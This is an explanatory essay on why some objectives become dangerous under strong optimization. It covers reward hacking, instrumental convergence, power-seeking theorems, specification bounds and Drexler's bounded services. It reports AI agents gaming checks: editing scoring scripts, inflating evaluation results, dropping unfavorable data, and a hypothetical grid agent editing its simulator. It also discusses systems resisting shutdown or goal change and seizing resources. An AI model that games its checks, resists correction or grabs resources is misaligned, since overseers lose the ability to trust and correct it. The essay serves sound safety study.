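# What Makes an Objective Dangerous to Optimize Strongly

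## What an objective is, and why fitting a line is harmless

An objective is a measure that ranks options, such as the length of a delivery route, the profit of a firm or the error of a forecast. An optimizer is any process that searches a set of options for those that score highly on an objective. Statisticians, engineers and logistics companies routinely run optimizers. So does most machine learning, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's error on some data is low. Almost none of this worries anyone. Yet many writers on artificial intelligence hold that some objectives would become dangerous if a very capable system pursued them, including mundane ones such as making paperclips. Since both cases are optimization, the difference must come from the objective or from what surrounds it.

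### The parts of an optimization problem

Every optimization problem has a search process, a measure, a domain and a path by which the chosen option reaches the world. The domain is the set of options the search can choose from, together with what those options can affect. The path is easy to overlook because it is short in textbook problems.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write the path into the mathematics. In their model an agent picks a policy (a complete plan of behavior), an environment turns the policy into an outcome, and a reward function attaches a number to the outcome. The agent picks the policy π that makes this sum over outcomes o as large as possible:

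Σ ρ(o | π) · r(o)

Here ρ(o | π) is the probability that policy π leads to outcome o, and r(o) is the reward for that outcome. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent got there. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist; "outcome-based" is a plainer name. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as engineers do when they train a system to copy what people did.

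### Fitting a line

Take the three points (0,1), (1,3) and (2,4). The task is to find the line y = ax + b that comes closest to them, where "closest" means the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps:

E(a, b) = (b − 1)² + (a + b − 3)² + (2a + b − 4)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 3a + 3b = 8 and 5a + 3b = 11, so the slope a is 1.5 and the intercept b is 7/6. This line misses the points by 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, and the squares of those gaps add up to 1/6.

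A faster computer can't improve on that. Any other line has slope 1.5 + u and intercept 7/6 + v for some u and v, and its error works out to 1/6 + v² + (u + v)² + (2u + v)², which is never below 1/6. Effort beyond a little arithmetic earns nothing. The options are also very tame: every one of them is a pair of numbers, and no pair of numbers buys hardware or disables an off switch. The worst thing in the domain is a bad line. (Some writers hope to prove the same of much richer domains.)

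Line fitting searches inside a model and takes no action in the world, but that alone does not make it safe. The essay *Selection vs Control* draws roughly this distinction between searching and acting. A selection process, such as an algorithm that tries out many settings for a neural network, generates candidates, tests each one and outputs the best. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and every adjustment along the way affects the result. Line fitting is pure selection, but one process is often nested inside the other. A chess program searches through thousands of imagined moves to play one real game, and a planning program searches a model of the world so that somebody can carry out the plan. Where the search happens therefore matters less than whether the score depends on what happens after the output leaves the program.

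Suppose the three points are a shop's weekly sales. The fitted line forecasts 17/3 for week 3, about 5.7 units, and the manager orders stock to match. If the program's score is its error on the three stored points, nothing the manager does can change it. If the score also includes the error on week 3, the manager's order can affect it. A forecast of 2 leads the manager to order 2 and the shop sells out, so a bad forecast ends up with zero error for that week.

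Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build a safety proposal on this difference. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and training never selects among versions of it based on the effects of its deployed answers. They argue that using those effects as a training signal would create pressure to steer the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related point that a system maximizing its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable. People still act on a fixed-data predictor's answers, so those answers affect the world, but training does not reward the predictor for pushing the world in any particular direction. This rule applies only within a single training run. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations into the dataset for the next run, and it is less clear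 how well training stays separate from the effects of deployed answers over many runs.

### When the program can edit the data

If the program can also write to the file that holds the three points, it can reduce the error by changing the data. Changing the middle point from 3 to 2.5 puts all three points on the line y = 1.5x + 1, so the error is zero. Deleting any one point also brings the error to zero, because a line runs through the two that remain. Both changes give a lower error than the best line for the original data. The statistician gets a perfect fit to altered data, and if the points were patients' responses to three doses of a drug, the task is no longer harmless.

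The editable file is a side channel, a route to a high score that the designer did not intend or did not know was open. Exploiting it requires no malice, because the search ranks options by their error, which is calculated the same way whether or not the data are real. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprises from machine learning, traces the field's discoveries and its exploits to the same optimization process. Its best-known discovery is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which some players first took for an operator's mistake. AlphaGo could choose only among legal moves, whereas a search that can edit files can also change the data used to calculate its score.

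Similar cases have occurred in practice. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff at Meta read the results of A/B tests, experiments that show different users different versions of a product. Fixed code computes every number in the agent's reports, which protects the arithmetic but leaves the choice of data open. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended removing readings on unfavorable days, which amounts to deleting the awkward point and refitting the line. Nobody had made statistical significance the agent's objective, but its users wanted good news, and Daley and colleagues liken the behavior to the known tendency of language models to please. The team now audits finished sessions for such exclusions.

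In a more controlled test, *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave two small open language models three machine-learning tasks and asked them to improve a test score. When the models could edit the scoring script, half the runs ended with a compromised score. When the researchers computed the score from a clean outside copy, none did, but the runs took roughly 25 to 31% longer. The paper counts any change to the scoring script as a tampering attempt, so some attempts may have been clumsy mistakes, though the reported scores were higher than the true ones. Even with the script locked, a scripted attacker could still read the test answers during training. Stronger systems have done similar things. In early runs of *PostTrainBench* (2026), which has agents train language models, the Codex coding agent modified the evaluation code to inflate its scores.

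### Paperclips and the five features

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He thought it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal.

This task differs from line fitting in five ways, any of which could make its objective dangerous to optimize strongly. We can therefore learn little from the comparison alone about which differences matter.

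The openness of the domain is how much of the world the available options can affect. Whether the objective is open-ended or bounded is a separate feature. The score for an open-ended objective can nearly always rise further if the system does more in the world, while for a bounded objective, such as "make a hundred paperclips", more effort past some point earns little or nothing. The time horizon is how far into the future results still count towards the score. Side channels, discussed above, are another feature. The last feature is whether the objective asks for the best option or only a good enough one. Accepting any option that clears a set bar is called satisficing.

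| Feature | Fitting the line | Fitting with an editable file | As many paperclips as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness of domain | Pairs of numbers | Pairs of numbers and changes to the file | Anything a capable system can do |
| Limit on the target | Error stops at 1/6 | Error stops at 0 | None, short of running out of matter |
| Time horizon | None; later events don't count | None; later events don't count | Unlimited, unless someone sets a deadline |
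| Side channels | None | Altering or deleting points | Depends on how the system counts paperclips |
| Best or good enough | Best | Best | Best |

The bottom row is the same in every column because all the tasks ask for the best. Fitting a line does too, and it is harmless, so asking for the best can't be enough to make a task dangerous, though it might still matter in combination with something else. The features also aren't independent, since opening the domain by one file created the side channel in the middle column.

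### Two hazards

The paperclip story combines two things that can go wrong, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The first is the gathering of resources. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry gives the example of a system with the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, which might convert all available mass into computer processors. Nothing is wrong with the measure in this case. A correct proof is exactly what the mathematicians wanted, and the danger lies wholly in the means. (Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different goals share such means.)

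The other hazard is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose. The same entry describes a hypothetical system that maximizes the number of smiles, as a proxy for human happiness, and reconfigures human faces to get them. Reward hacking can also happen with almost no resources. The edited data file is a pure case, because the edit takes only one keystroke.

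Separating the hazards affects what we can conclude from the evidence. Marklund and colleagues point out that most reported examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective, so a long list of such examples is not yet a reason to expect catastrophe. An objective that measures exactly what the designer wants can still carry the resource hazard, as the Riemann case shows. Some objectives carry both hazards. A factory owner who wants profit but asks for paperclips has chosen a poor proxy for profit and a count with no upper limit.

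### Optimization pressure

How hard a system optimizes is a separate matter from what it optimizes for. Optimization pressure measures how far a search shifts the choice towards high-scoring options. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, represent it by a number k, zero or larger. At k = 0 the search changes nothing. As k grows the expected score never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers on the highest-scoring options. Their main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, picks option x with probability

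P(x) = p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) ÷ Σ p(y) · e^(k·g(y))

where p(x) is the prior, meaning the chance of picking x with no optimization at all, and g(x) is the score. The sum runs over every option y and makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the program has three options for the three points: a flat line at their average height of 8/3, with a squared error of 14/3; the best line fitted to the unedited data, with a squared error of 1/6; and editing the data, which reduces the error to 0. The score is minus the squared error. The prior probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%; these are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. At k = 1, the weights are 0.5 · e^(−14/3) ≈ 0.005, 0.4 · e^(−1/6) ≈ 0.339 and 0.1 · e^0 = 0.1. Dividing each by their total of about 0.443 gives the probabilities in the middle column.

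| Option | Squared error | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 14/3 | 50% | 1% | about 0% |
| Best honest line | 1/6 | 40% | 76% | 43% |
| Edited data | 0 | 10% | 23% | 57% |

The average reported error falls steadily, from 2.4 to 0.18 to 0.07, so anyone watching only that number would see constant improvement. But the chance of getting the honest line rises and then falls, and by k = 30 it is below 3%. This happens because mild pressure mostly weeds out the bad line, while strong pressure makes the tiny gap between 1/6 and 0 matter. If the file is locked, so that only the two lines remain, the same pressure improves the result. The honest line's chance is then practically 100% at k = 10 and gets even closer to certainty as k increases.

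k has the drawback of depending on the score's units. If every score doubles, k = 1 does what k = 2 did before. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, instead measure pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an option's new probability and its old one. In the small case, this is about 0.64 at k = 1 and 1.02 at k = 10. The two measures are related because the Boltzmann formula is also the exact solution to a different problem, maximizing the average score minus 1/k times the divergence. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, physicists know this result as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Aouad and colleagues start from earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which a language model's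 true reward first rose with the square root of the divergence and then, past some point, stalled or fell.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses a cruder measure of optimization strength, which keeps only the top-scoring fraction of the options and shrinks that fraction towards zero. In the small case, the honest line has a four in five chance if we keep the top half of the prior, but only the edited data remains if we keep the top tenth.

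Four views differ on when optimizing an objective strongly is dangerous. The first is that most open-ended objectives reward gaining resources. The second is that people can optimize bounded tasks hard without danger. The third is that the danger comes from imperfect measures, and the fourth is that an objective's form predicts little about power-seeking. Their proponents disagree about whether a limited target limits the effort spent on it, whether a short time horizon removes the reason to gather resources, whether designers can keep a task within its intended boundaries, and whether aiming for good enough is safer than aiming for the best. They also disagree about whether trained AI systems follow the form of their objectives.

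## The view that most open-ended objectives reward gaining resources

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, imagined the Riemann machine turning the planet into computers to help find a proof. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains the reasoning. The machine looks for the plan most likely to end in a proof. More computers make a proof more likely, and leaving matter to people who would use it for something else makes one less likely. The machine may predict correctly that people would hate the plan, but its objective doesn't include their disapproval.

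People who hold that most open-ended objectives reward gaining resources argue that much the same plan scores highest whether the objective concerns the Riemann hypothesis, paperclips, chess or digits of pi. On this view, the hazard comes from scoring outcomes in a world where the system can do a great deal, and hardly depends on which outcomes the objective favors.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) gave the argument its early general form in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) illustrated these drives with a robot that only plays chess.

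The chess robot picks whichever plan it expects to win the most games. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games, so plans that keep people away from the switch score higher. Faster hardware improves every later game, so plans that obtain hardware also score higher, regardless of who owned it before. If someone changes the robot's goal to checkers, it will stop winning at chess, so plans that protect the goal score higher as well. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's site, adds money, which the robot could spend on chess books and tutors. An essay in Scientific American applies the same reasoning to a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee while it is off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

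Omohundro also considered a chess robot whose objective is to raise the number in an internal register that counts its wins. The robot can do this by editing the register instead of playing chess. Omohundro proposed defining the objective by what happens in the world, so that only real wins count. This removes the reward for editing the register but does not reduce the danger that the robot will seek resources, because winning real games takes hardware.

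Omohundro also did not expect designers to achieve much by forbidding the dangerous steps. If a system would score higher after modifying itself, an operating-system barrier is one more problem for it to solve. If its designers make it averse to editing its own code, it might build a second program to do the job.

Omohundro also argued that every advanced system would end up as a maximizer of outcomes, whatever its original design. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, using up time and fuel without becoming better off by its own standards. Omohundro thought that self-improving systems would find and remove such inconsistencies. A theorem from economics shows that a system without them behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some score.

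This step looks weaker than the rest. Bostrom (2012) noted in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by keeping inconsistent beliefs, and saves some effort, if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. The same seems true of inconsistent preferences. But the chess argument doesn't need this step if the system already chooses its plans by their outcomes, as the robot does.

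### Why expansion might pay

Bostrom named the general claim instrumental convergence and discussed five means that would help with a wide range of goals: surviving, keeping the same goals, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. He thought "drive" was a misleading word for these, since people file tax returns without feeling any drive to do so.

One might expect a system with modest aims to stop gathering resources once it has enough. Bostrom replied that mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including backups and defenses, while the cost of getting more would keep falling. A single self-copying space probe could go on to settle much of the reachable universe for the price of one launch. If expansion costs almost nothing, a tiny benefit is enough to justify it. Even a system that cared only about its home planet could use distant stars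 to power computers that plan the planet's future, and to build defenses around it. (Bostrom thought the point might extend to a goal of exactly 32 paperclips.)

The argument is weaker when resources are hard to gain. Bostrom allowed that getting more may not be worth the effort for a system that has no easy way to gather resources, or whose rivals have already taken them. His strong conclusion applies to a system with mature technology and no serious opposition. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he went further and called existential catastrophe the default outcome of creating such a system. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to examine that claim.

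Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states that a maximizer would use every joule of energy it could get if, for every plan, there is another plan that scores higher and uses one more joule. Making as many paperclips as possible meets this condition. Keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible also meets it if using up another star would raise the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, because a maximizer chooses the higher-scoring plan even when the gain is small.

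Showing that resources help with a goal doesn't show that the best plan gathers them, because something else might help more. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket will get you to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. Refuting the claim about resources would require a plan that gathers none and still beats every plan that gathers some. That seems unlikely, because so many different plans count as gathering resources. Arbital makes an exception for systems that have both a bounded task and a penalty on their effects.

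However, the joule condition comes close to assuming its conclusion. If one more joule always raises the score, the objective obviously rewards gaining energy. The claim that most objectives meet this condition needs an argument.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to supply one. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and each state carries a reward. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

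POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward an agent starting there can expect, and E averages over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step's reward counts compared with the step before. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

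Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it enters state A and stays there permanently. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose to settle in B, C or D. Each state's reward is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only the long run counts (discounting can change the answer). Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is best with probability 3/4. The junction also has more power, in the sense that the robot can expect more reward from there. It can take the largest of three draws, which averages 3/4, while A averages 1/2. The probability and the average are both 3/4 because the chance that A's reward falls below any given number between 0 and 1 equals that number.

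The robot benefits from the junction because it can choose there. If it instead ended up at B, C or D with equal probability, going right would be worth the average of the three rewards, which is as likely to be below A's reward as above it.

People don't choose objectives at random, so Turner and colleagues also prove results that don't assume random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the final states in 24 ways. The robot should go left in the 6 assignments that give A the largest number, and right in the other 18.

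The general proof works by swapping rewards. If left is best under some assignment of rewards, exchanging the rewards of A and B gives B the top reward and makes right best. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so right must be best at least as often as left. Right is also best whenever C or D has the top reward, so it is best more often. The swap works because the right side of the fork contains a copy of the left side, with B in place of A, which is the symmetry the theorem requires. When Turner and colleagues write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that if we shuffle any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the results favor it as oppose it.

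Suppose A is the state in which the robot is off. The robot can't leave A, but while it is on it can often reach many final states. If 1,000 of them are on the right and no two rewards are equal, the robot should avoid being switched off in 1,000 out of every 1,001 cases, or about 99.9%. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man. When a ghost blocks the way to the left, most ways of scoring the game favor going right and staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

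This argument improves on the chess robot example because its conclusion follows from the structure of the environment rather than from intuitions about what machines would want. But "most" allows exceptions, and designers may aim for one. If the 10 is on A, for example, the best policy is to switch off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to specify ones that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

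Their theorems are also about optimal policies, policies that no other policy outscores, and learned policies rarely reach that standard. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. In the later thesis, Turner extends the results to many non-optimal procedures that a change of settings can redirect towards other outcomes. Turner thinks useful training processes often have this property.

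Seeking power can be suboptimal for most reward functions. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues built, an agent can choose between an action leading to a state with power 3/4 and one leading to a state with power 2/3. The action that gains more power is best for only a third of reward functions.

A larger gap is that their model doesn't settle what happens to other people. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others. Without that step, the theorem is only about keeping options open, which can mean avoiding harm. By the same mathematics, a robot crossing a room usually does better not to break a vase, since nobody can unbreak it. To conclude that the system is dangerous, we must also assume that people control things it could use, and that taking them would hinder its objective less than trading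 for them or leaving them alone. That assumption is plausible for a system far more capable than everyone around it, but much less plausible for one that people can still stop.

### What it takes to specify a safe objective

If designers aim for good objectives, the share of arbitrary objectives that reward gaining resources may overstate the risk. Marklund and colleagues therefore study how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must contain to be safe.

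Proponents of this view see outcome-based objectives as the source of both the promise and the danger of superintelligent systems. A designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. An action-based objective, such as imitating human experts, requires somebody to know which actions are good. An outcome-based objective leaves the system free to go beyond human knowledge, which also lets it use strategies that no human has examined.

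In their model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The agent instead optimizes a proxy that contains only some of this information. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

- **An uninformed policy** contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A humanoid robot that runs a random, untrained neural network will fall over and lie there. It is useless, but the world carries on as before. Marklund and colleagues call the best expected result from such a policy the contemporary value.
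- **An uninformed reward** contains no information about the designer's preferences or the environment, but a fully capable agent optimizes it. If a superintelligent robot had a random neural network as its reward function, it would rearrange the world to fit a pattern that nobody chose. The best expected result from such a reward is the primordial value.

Marklund and colleagues consider settings where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. They place a safety threshold between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic. In a catastrophe in this sense, a very capable system leaves the designer worse off than a useless one would have. The system need not be hostile, although one that maximized the opposite of the designer's preferences could do even worse.

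Minsky's machine has a misspecified objective in these terms. It may recognize proofs perfectly, but the mathematicians also care about the planet, which the objective "prove the Riemann hypothesis" leaves out.

Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid as it is, managed by people. One that acts at random would struggle to write a change that the utility company's engineers accept, let alone cause a disaster. But suppose a very capable agent maximizes a score based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, which reduces the outage count, and edits the simulator so that the new code still passes. The grid then looks more reliable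 than ever, but the protective shutdowns fail to trigger when a serious fault occurs.

The agent in this story edits a test, much like the program in the first section that edits its data file, but the path from the agent's output to the world is far longer. It never seizes a resource or resists shutdown. Marklund and colleagues' work therefore supports the idea that outcome-based objectives are dangerous in open domains, but the danger comes from a flawed measure. Their theorem gives no reason to worry about an objective that states all of the designer's preferences correctly.

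### The theorem

Theorem 1 gives the smallest amount of information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain for the agent's expected performance to reach the safety threshold:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ p) · D(T ‖ b)

Here T is the safety threshold and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability b:

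D(T ‖ b) = T · log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) · log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b))

The remaining quantity, p, is attainability, the chance that a capable agent aiming for a given outcome can bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The theorem uses the largest such chance across outcomes.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 0.5 · log₂(50) + 0.5 · log₂(0.505), or 2.82 − 0.49, which is about 2.3 bits. Dividing D by an attainability of one in a billion gives about 2.3 billion bits.

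A simplified case shows where the billion comes from. Give every outcome one of a billion labels, and suppose that only outcomes with one particular label will be possible. The designer has to fix the objective before anyone knows which label that is. Under each label, the agent will choose the possible outcome that the proxy ranks highest, so that outcome must be safe at least half the time, averaged over the labels. An outcome picked at random would be safe 1% of the time. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% takes about 2.3 bits of information, which the designer has to supply for every label. Marklund and colleagues compare the objective to a contingency plan, which has to list an alternative for every case in which the preferred outcome is impossible.

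| Baseline b | Attainability p | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a billion | 9 billion bits |

The requirement depends much more on attainability than on the baseline. Making outcomes a million times harder to attain multiplies the requirement by a million, while lowering the baseline by a factor of ten thousand multiplies it by only about four.

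It is unclear whether 2.3 billion bits is too many. That is roughly 290 megabytes, which would fit on an old phone. But a person's choice between two options provides at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least 2.3 billion of them. Large collections of text contain far more data than this, but only the part relevant to the designer's preferences counts.

Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers. In the power-grid case, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. With millions or billions of outcomes in the contingency plan, the total becomes prohibitive. But D measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be much less than a full description of one. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be around 1 in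 2^(16 trillion). That might be right for records made of random characters, since nearly all of them would be gibberish. It seems much less likely to be right if a short rule can separate the gibberish from records of a working grid.

### Similar outcomes

The theorem excludes such short rules because it assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If the designer tells the agent that one blackout is bad, the agent learns nothing about a blackout a minute later. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for an extreme form of generalization. They sort the outcomes into groups so that every outcome in a group has the same reward, while the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that a capable agent can reach at least one outcome in the group.

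They argue that grouping outcomes would not help much. In a deterministic environment, if either all or none of the outcomes in each group are attainable, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the multiplier is still a billion.

This depends heavily on similar outcomes being attainable or unattainable together. Suppose instead that a group contains a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with a one-in-a-billion chance. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, so the multiplier drops from a billion to about 1.6 and the requirement from 2.3 billion bits to under 4. Real groups presumably lie between these extremes. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers a vast number of possible records, and a capable agent could surely produce one of them in most environments. The theorem only sets a minimum, so a low requirement doesn't prove that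 a few bits would suffice. But the case for an astronomical minimum depends on how outcomes cluster, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

The theorem also assumes that the outcomes the agent can bring about are independent of the ones the designer likes. This may be too pessimistic today, because people have long used fuses, locks and laws to make good outcomes easier to reach and bad ones harder. As systems become more capable, they might get past many of these safeguards, which would make the assumption more realistic.

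### Less capability, or later corrections

Another of their results, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with limited capabilities. The agent starts from a uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies, and a pressure parameter λ limits how far it can move from there. The penalty for moving away is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so λ plays the same role as k in the Boltzmann optimizer. If some of the starting policies may turn out better than others, then for any information budget, however small, there is a proxy within the budget and a level of pressure at which the agent beats the contemporary value.

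In an invented example, the grid agent chooses from 1,000 possible code changes, all equally likely at the start. Of these, 899 do little (proxy score 0, true value 0.5), 100 are useful repairs (proxy score 1, true value 0.9) and one loosens the safety limits (proxy score 2, true value −1). With no optimization pressure (λ = 0), the average true value is 0.54. At λ = 2 it rises to 0.63, because the agent shifts mostly towards the repairs. At λ = 10 it falls to −0.99, because the agent almost always loosens the limits.

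Developers already limit pressure in roughly this way when they keep a language model close to its original version during later training, or stop that training early. But Goldilocks' Law only establishes that a good level of pressure exists. As with the edited data file, the proxy score keeps rising past the best point, so developers can't tell from the score that they have passed it. Marklund and colleagues point out that limiting capability also limits how much good the system can do, which is a serious loss if the aim was to cure cancer.

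Marklund and colleagues find more promise in dropping the assumption that the designer fixes the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. People can usually patch an objective after they notice a particular failure, and the theorem doesn't cover a designer who keeps doing so. They describe three ways for an agent to keep learning what the designer wants: getting the designer's feedback on its actions, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and picking up evidence from the environment. The designer would then need to plan only for the contingencies that come up. They call for research into when such updating averts catastrophe.

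Continued correction helps only if the system allows it and the early mistakes are survivable. The grid operator can't undo a nationwide blackout by revising the score afterwards. And if Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a system committed to its current objective has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. Much then depends on whether the system treats a correction as new information about its existing goal or as an attempt to replace that goal.

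## The view that bounded tasks can be optimized hard without danger

K. Eric Drexler thinks that most tasks people want done are unlike that of Omohundro's chess robot, which can keep raising its score by doing more in the world. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, each of which finishes a limited job with limited resources. Together, he argued, these services could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. On this view, people can optimize each service as hard as they like, and harder optimization may even make it safer.

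### Race cars and buses

Drexler expects strong optimization to remove abilities that an AI system's task doesn't require, provided the developers' score subtracts something for size and running time. He writes that well-optimized components will "have no spare time to daydream about world domination". For example, a translation program that can also plan delivery routes needs a larger network and translates no better for it, so harder optimization under such a score will remove the route planning. Engineers who optimize a car for speed likewise take out the extra seats because weight slows it down.

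He attaches two conditions to this. The objective should be bounded in space, time and scope, so that distant or later effects add nothing to the score. The score should also fall when the system uses resources or causes side effects that matter to people. With the bounds alone, the system has no reason to aim for distant effects, but it may still cause some by accident. If side effects also lower the score, stronger optimization reduces them, because a plan that avoids a side effect scores higher than an otherwise equal plan that doesn't.

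The comparison with a race car is imperfect because the car's engineers do the optimizing, whereas the chess robot itself optimizes every time it compares plans. Optimization during development removes abilities that don't help with the task, but it strengthens the ones that do. A system optimized to run a shipping company will end up understanding ports, contracts and people. After that, only the limits and penalties in its objective discourage it from using that understanding too widely.

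AI developers have also departed from the race car example by training one large language model on a huge range of text and then using it for translation, programming and mathematics. Four years after his original study, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that the study's abstract model fit reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He had argued in 2019 that people could apply broadly trained skills to bounded tasks. But if one model has all these abilities, the limits on what it does have to come from the task.

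### A small goal with an enormous subgoal

Bostrom claimed that survival and resources are useful for achieving a wide range of goals. Drexler points out that this range doesn't include every goal, and that Bostrom's discussion assumes goals that concern the future. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that's right, a superintelligent system could have the goal of translating a single sentence, and it would get no net benefit from protecting itself for years or acquiring a data center.

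However, a narrow goal isn't enough to make a task safe to optimize hard. Drexler concedes this with an example he credits to a conversation with Minsky in about 1990. A system whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess might turn everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery. A chess game has only 64 squares and a definite end, but "best possible" sets no limit on how much computing goes into each move, and the goal includes no penalty for using more.

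Some invented numbers show what Drexler's conditions add. Suppose a system with n computers finds the best move with probability 1 − 1/(10n). One computer gives it a 90% chance and ten give it 99%. The chance keeps rising with n, so a system that maximizes it always has a use for more. Now subtract a charge c for each computer:

score = 1 − 1/(10n) − c·n

This score is highest when n is the square root of 0.1/c.

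| Charge per computer | Best number of computers | Chance of finding the best move |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Approaches 100% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 99.9% |
| 0.000000001 | 10,000 | 99.999% |

With a charge of 0.001, a stronger optimizer just settles on ten computers more reliably. Bostrom's suggestion that mature technology could make expansion almost free seems to threaten this result, since the best number grows as the charge shrinks. But Drexler notes that the charge for computing doesn't have to match its market price. Developers can set it wherever they like in order to shape the system. (A charge would also discourage a system from checking its own work endlessly.)

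The charge has to cover everything the system uses. If it applies only to computers the system rents, computers it breaks into are free, and the system has no reason to stop at ten. Drexler's penalty for side effects could close this gap, because taking over other people's computers harms their owners. But somebody has to measure the side effects. Drexler suggests training models on large collections of human opinions to predict what people would approve of. These predictions are themselves a proxy, and a strong optimizer might find harms they miss.

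Drexler expects that a world of bounded services would still gather some resources, because companies that sell useful services will earn money and buy more computers. He calls this a tropism, the biologist's word for growth like that of plants towards light, and he thinks it is a mistake to see a single will behind it. He also warns that linked services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he calls for more study of how to avoid this. Showing that each service is bounded is therefore not enough to rule out danger.

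### Broad knowledge in a bounded task

Drexler uses translation to argue that keeping a system safe doesn't always require limiting what it knows. A good translator has to know about sports, chemistry, history and human motives. Google's translation networks had already learned some of this from tens of millions of pairs of sentences. Researchers found that one multilingual network had similar internal codes for sentences with the same meaning, whichever language they were in. Yet the system only turns one piece of text into another. Learning more chemistry makes it better at translating chemistry textbooks but doesn't give it another task.

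This depends on how developers score the translations. Comparing each one with a professional's version rewards accuracy. Training the system on customers' later ratings also rewards whatever pleases customers, so an angry letter might come out sounding polite. The customer's reaction then counts towards the score, as the manager's order did in the sales forecast.

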